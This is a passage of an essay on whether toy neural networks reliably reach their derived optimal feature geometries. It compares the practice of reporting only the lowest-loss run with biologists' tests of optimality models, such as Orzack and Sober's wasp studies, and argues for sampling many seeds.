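Here Ŵᵢ is the unit vector in the feature's direction. A feature that has a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an antipodal pair scores 1/2, one in a pentagon scores 2/5, and one the network does not represent scores 0. The scores clustered around a few values, including those for pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Counting the features in each cluster would give something like a success rate for each shape without selecting among runs, although the shapes within one network are not independent samples.

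But size alone doesn't prevent stalling. Safran and Shamir's student networks failed far more often as teacher and student grew, except when the student had at least two spare neurons. This suggests that spare neurons matter more than size. Most of the evidence for the defence also concerns averages, such as the loss, and networks with the same loss can still differ in structure.

Typical runs may also look like the best one. That isn't true of every model, as the cases of incidental polysemanticity and grid cells showed, but Elhage and colleagues had the 1,000 runs needed to check it for theirs. The defence may well be correct for the thousand-run figures, but readers can't tell without a count of the runs that resemble the best one.

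### How biologists test for optimality

Biologists have had a similar argument about how to get from "this would be the best design" to "this is why organisms have it". Researchers use an optimality model to calculate which trait would give an organism the highest fitness, then compare the prediction with real organisms. Adaptationism here means the view that natural selection by itself explains most traits.

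Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, separate three claims that researchers often run together:

- Natural selection played some role in the evolution of a trait.
- Natural selection was an important cause of it.
- Natural selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait, and the trait is locally optimal.

"Locally optimal" here means better than the alternatives available to the population. It does not refer to a local minimum.

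Orzack and Sober accept that a trait is optimal only if the model's numerical prediction fits the data by ordinary statistical standards and individuals do not differ significantly in how well they fit the prediction. The second condition is needed because a population can match the prediction on average even though no individual does.

Orzack and Sober's example of a successful model describes nesting in a digger wasp. A female either digs her own nest or enters another female's, and she makes about 12 of these choices in a six-week life. The model predicts the best mix of digging and entering. In a New Hampshire population, the observed mix was close to the prediction, and the females did not differ significantly from one another. Orzack and Sober therefore consider it reasonable to call the behaviour optimal there. The model did not fit in Michigan.

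Researchers measured the sex ratios of offspring in 12 strains of a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, and compared them with the predicted optimum. Most strains followed the predicted trend, but none matched the predicted values closely enough, and the strains differed significantly from one another. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was an important influence but that the evidence does not support optimality. They looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only these two sets of studies with both kinds of evidence.

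By this standard, a match with the lowest-loss run is weaker evidence than the population averages that Orzack and Sober consider insufficient, because an average includes every individual. A comparable wasp study would follow 1,000 females and describe only the most successful one. Orzack and Sober also warn that studying too few individuals favours the optimality model because real differences go unnoticed, and showing only one selected run hides all differences between runs.

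Their test is easy to apply to networks if each seed counts as an individual. Safran and Shamir's student networks pass it when the teacher has fewer than six neurons, because every run seemed to reach zero loss, but they fail it with 20 neurons. Those runs still removed most of the error, so descent on the loss was an important cause of where they ended, but knowing the global minimum would not have been enough to predict where that was.

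In a 1996 reply, Brandon and Rausher objected that this test combines two ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, they argued that local optimality is a separate claim, and that researchers should not use optimality models to test how important natural selection was. Small networks make this distinction clear. Under gradient flow on a fixed data set, only descent on the loss moves the weights. The starting weights and the loss fully determine that a run ends in a pentagon, even though the pentagon is not optimal.

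Brandon and Rausher also pointed out that the result depends on how far back the analysis goes. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, illustrates this with three variants of a trait. The fittest variant disappears by chance while it is still rare, and selection then spreads the second fittest through the population. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the analysis starts after the fittest variant has disappeared, but not if it starts earlier. Brandon and Rausher propose starting the analysis when all the relevant variants are present.

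The six-feature networks raise the same issue. If the analysis starts after the sixth output has died, the pentagon looks like the natural result of lowering the loss, but an earlier start would also require explaining why that output died. Under Brandon and Rausher's rule, the analysis would start from the whole distribution of initial weights, which in practice means looking at many seeds, because a particular set of weights may already commit the run to a pentagon.

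One could still defend the optimality claim by calling the pentagon optimal for a network with one dead output. Biologists often respond to a failed prediction in the same way, by adding a constraint to the model. Orzack and Sober accept this only if there is independent evidence for the constraint and individuals no longer differ in how well they fit the revised model. A dead output meets the first condition, since a researcher can check whether it responds to any input. Without such conditions, every spurious minimum would be optimal under some constraint, so the claim would be empty.

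In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik distinguishes two uses of optimality models. The strong use treats natural selection as the only important influence on the outcome, while the weak use aims only to represent selection's role accurately. She argues that biologists seldom intend the strong use. Most toy-model derivations also fit the weak use, since they describe what the loss favours without denying that the starting weights matter. A paper that intends only this can safely select the lowest-loss run, provided it doesn't describe the result as what networks learn.

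The derived optimum can also be a useful first guess. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, calls the biological version of this approach methodological adaptationism. Researchers look for good design first, and departures from the optimum can then point to other influences. Chen and colleagues' pentagons led to the discovery of the dead outputs in roughly this way. But this approach depends on seeing the departures, and selecting the lowest-loss run removes them.

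Godfrey-Smith would also compare optimality models with rivals of similar complexity that include other influences. For toy networks, the obvious rival is a model based on starting weights. It clearly does better for incidental polysemanticity, because the starting weights, unlike the loss, predict the average number of shared neurons.

### Where seeds differ from organisms

Networks trained from different seeds resemble organisms in that they are separate cases under shared conditions, and the variation among them shows how reliably a process reaches its optimum. But the optimality models that Orzack and Sober discuss assume that fitter organisms displace the others over many generations. Networks don't reproduce, and one with a low loss has no effect on those trained from other seeds. A researcher who keeps only the best run has eliminated the others, so the result can't be evidence that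 training eliminates them.

In some ways, a training run is more like an evolving population than an individual organism, because both change gradually from a starting point. Zhang mentions Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which began in 1988 with 12 genetically identical populations of *E. coli*. In 2003, after about 31,500 generations, Lenski's group found that some bacteria in one population had evolved the ability to use citrate as food when oxygen was present. A report on that population alone would show that evolution can produce this ability, but would mislead readers about how often it does.

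Seeds are easier to sample than biological traits. Zhang argues that biologists can't draw a representative sample of all traits because they have no clear list of what counts as a trait. For one recipe, a researcher can draw as many sets of starting weights as they want from a known distribution. But general claims, such as "small networks usually find the optimum", have the same problem as claims about all traits, because there is no obvious population of toy models to sample. Researchers also tend to choose tasks with clean solutions, so published models are unlikely to be representative.

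Networks also allow a direct test of the causal claim, which is rarely possible for traits that evolved long ago. A researcher could train the five-feature model twice from each of 1,000 sets of starting weights, once with data that make the pentagon optimal and once with data that make the antipodal pairs optimal. If most sets produced whichever arrangement was optimal, that would be good evidence that the difference in loss influences which structure forms. The starting weights would be the better explanation if nearly every set produced the same arrangement both times, even though the lowest-loss run would match the derived optimum in both cases.
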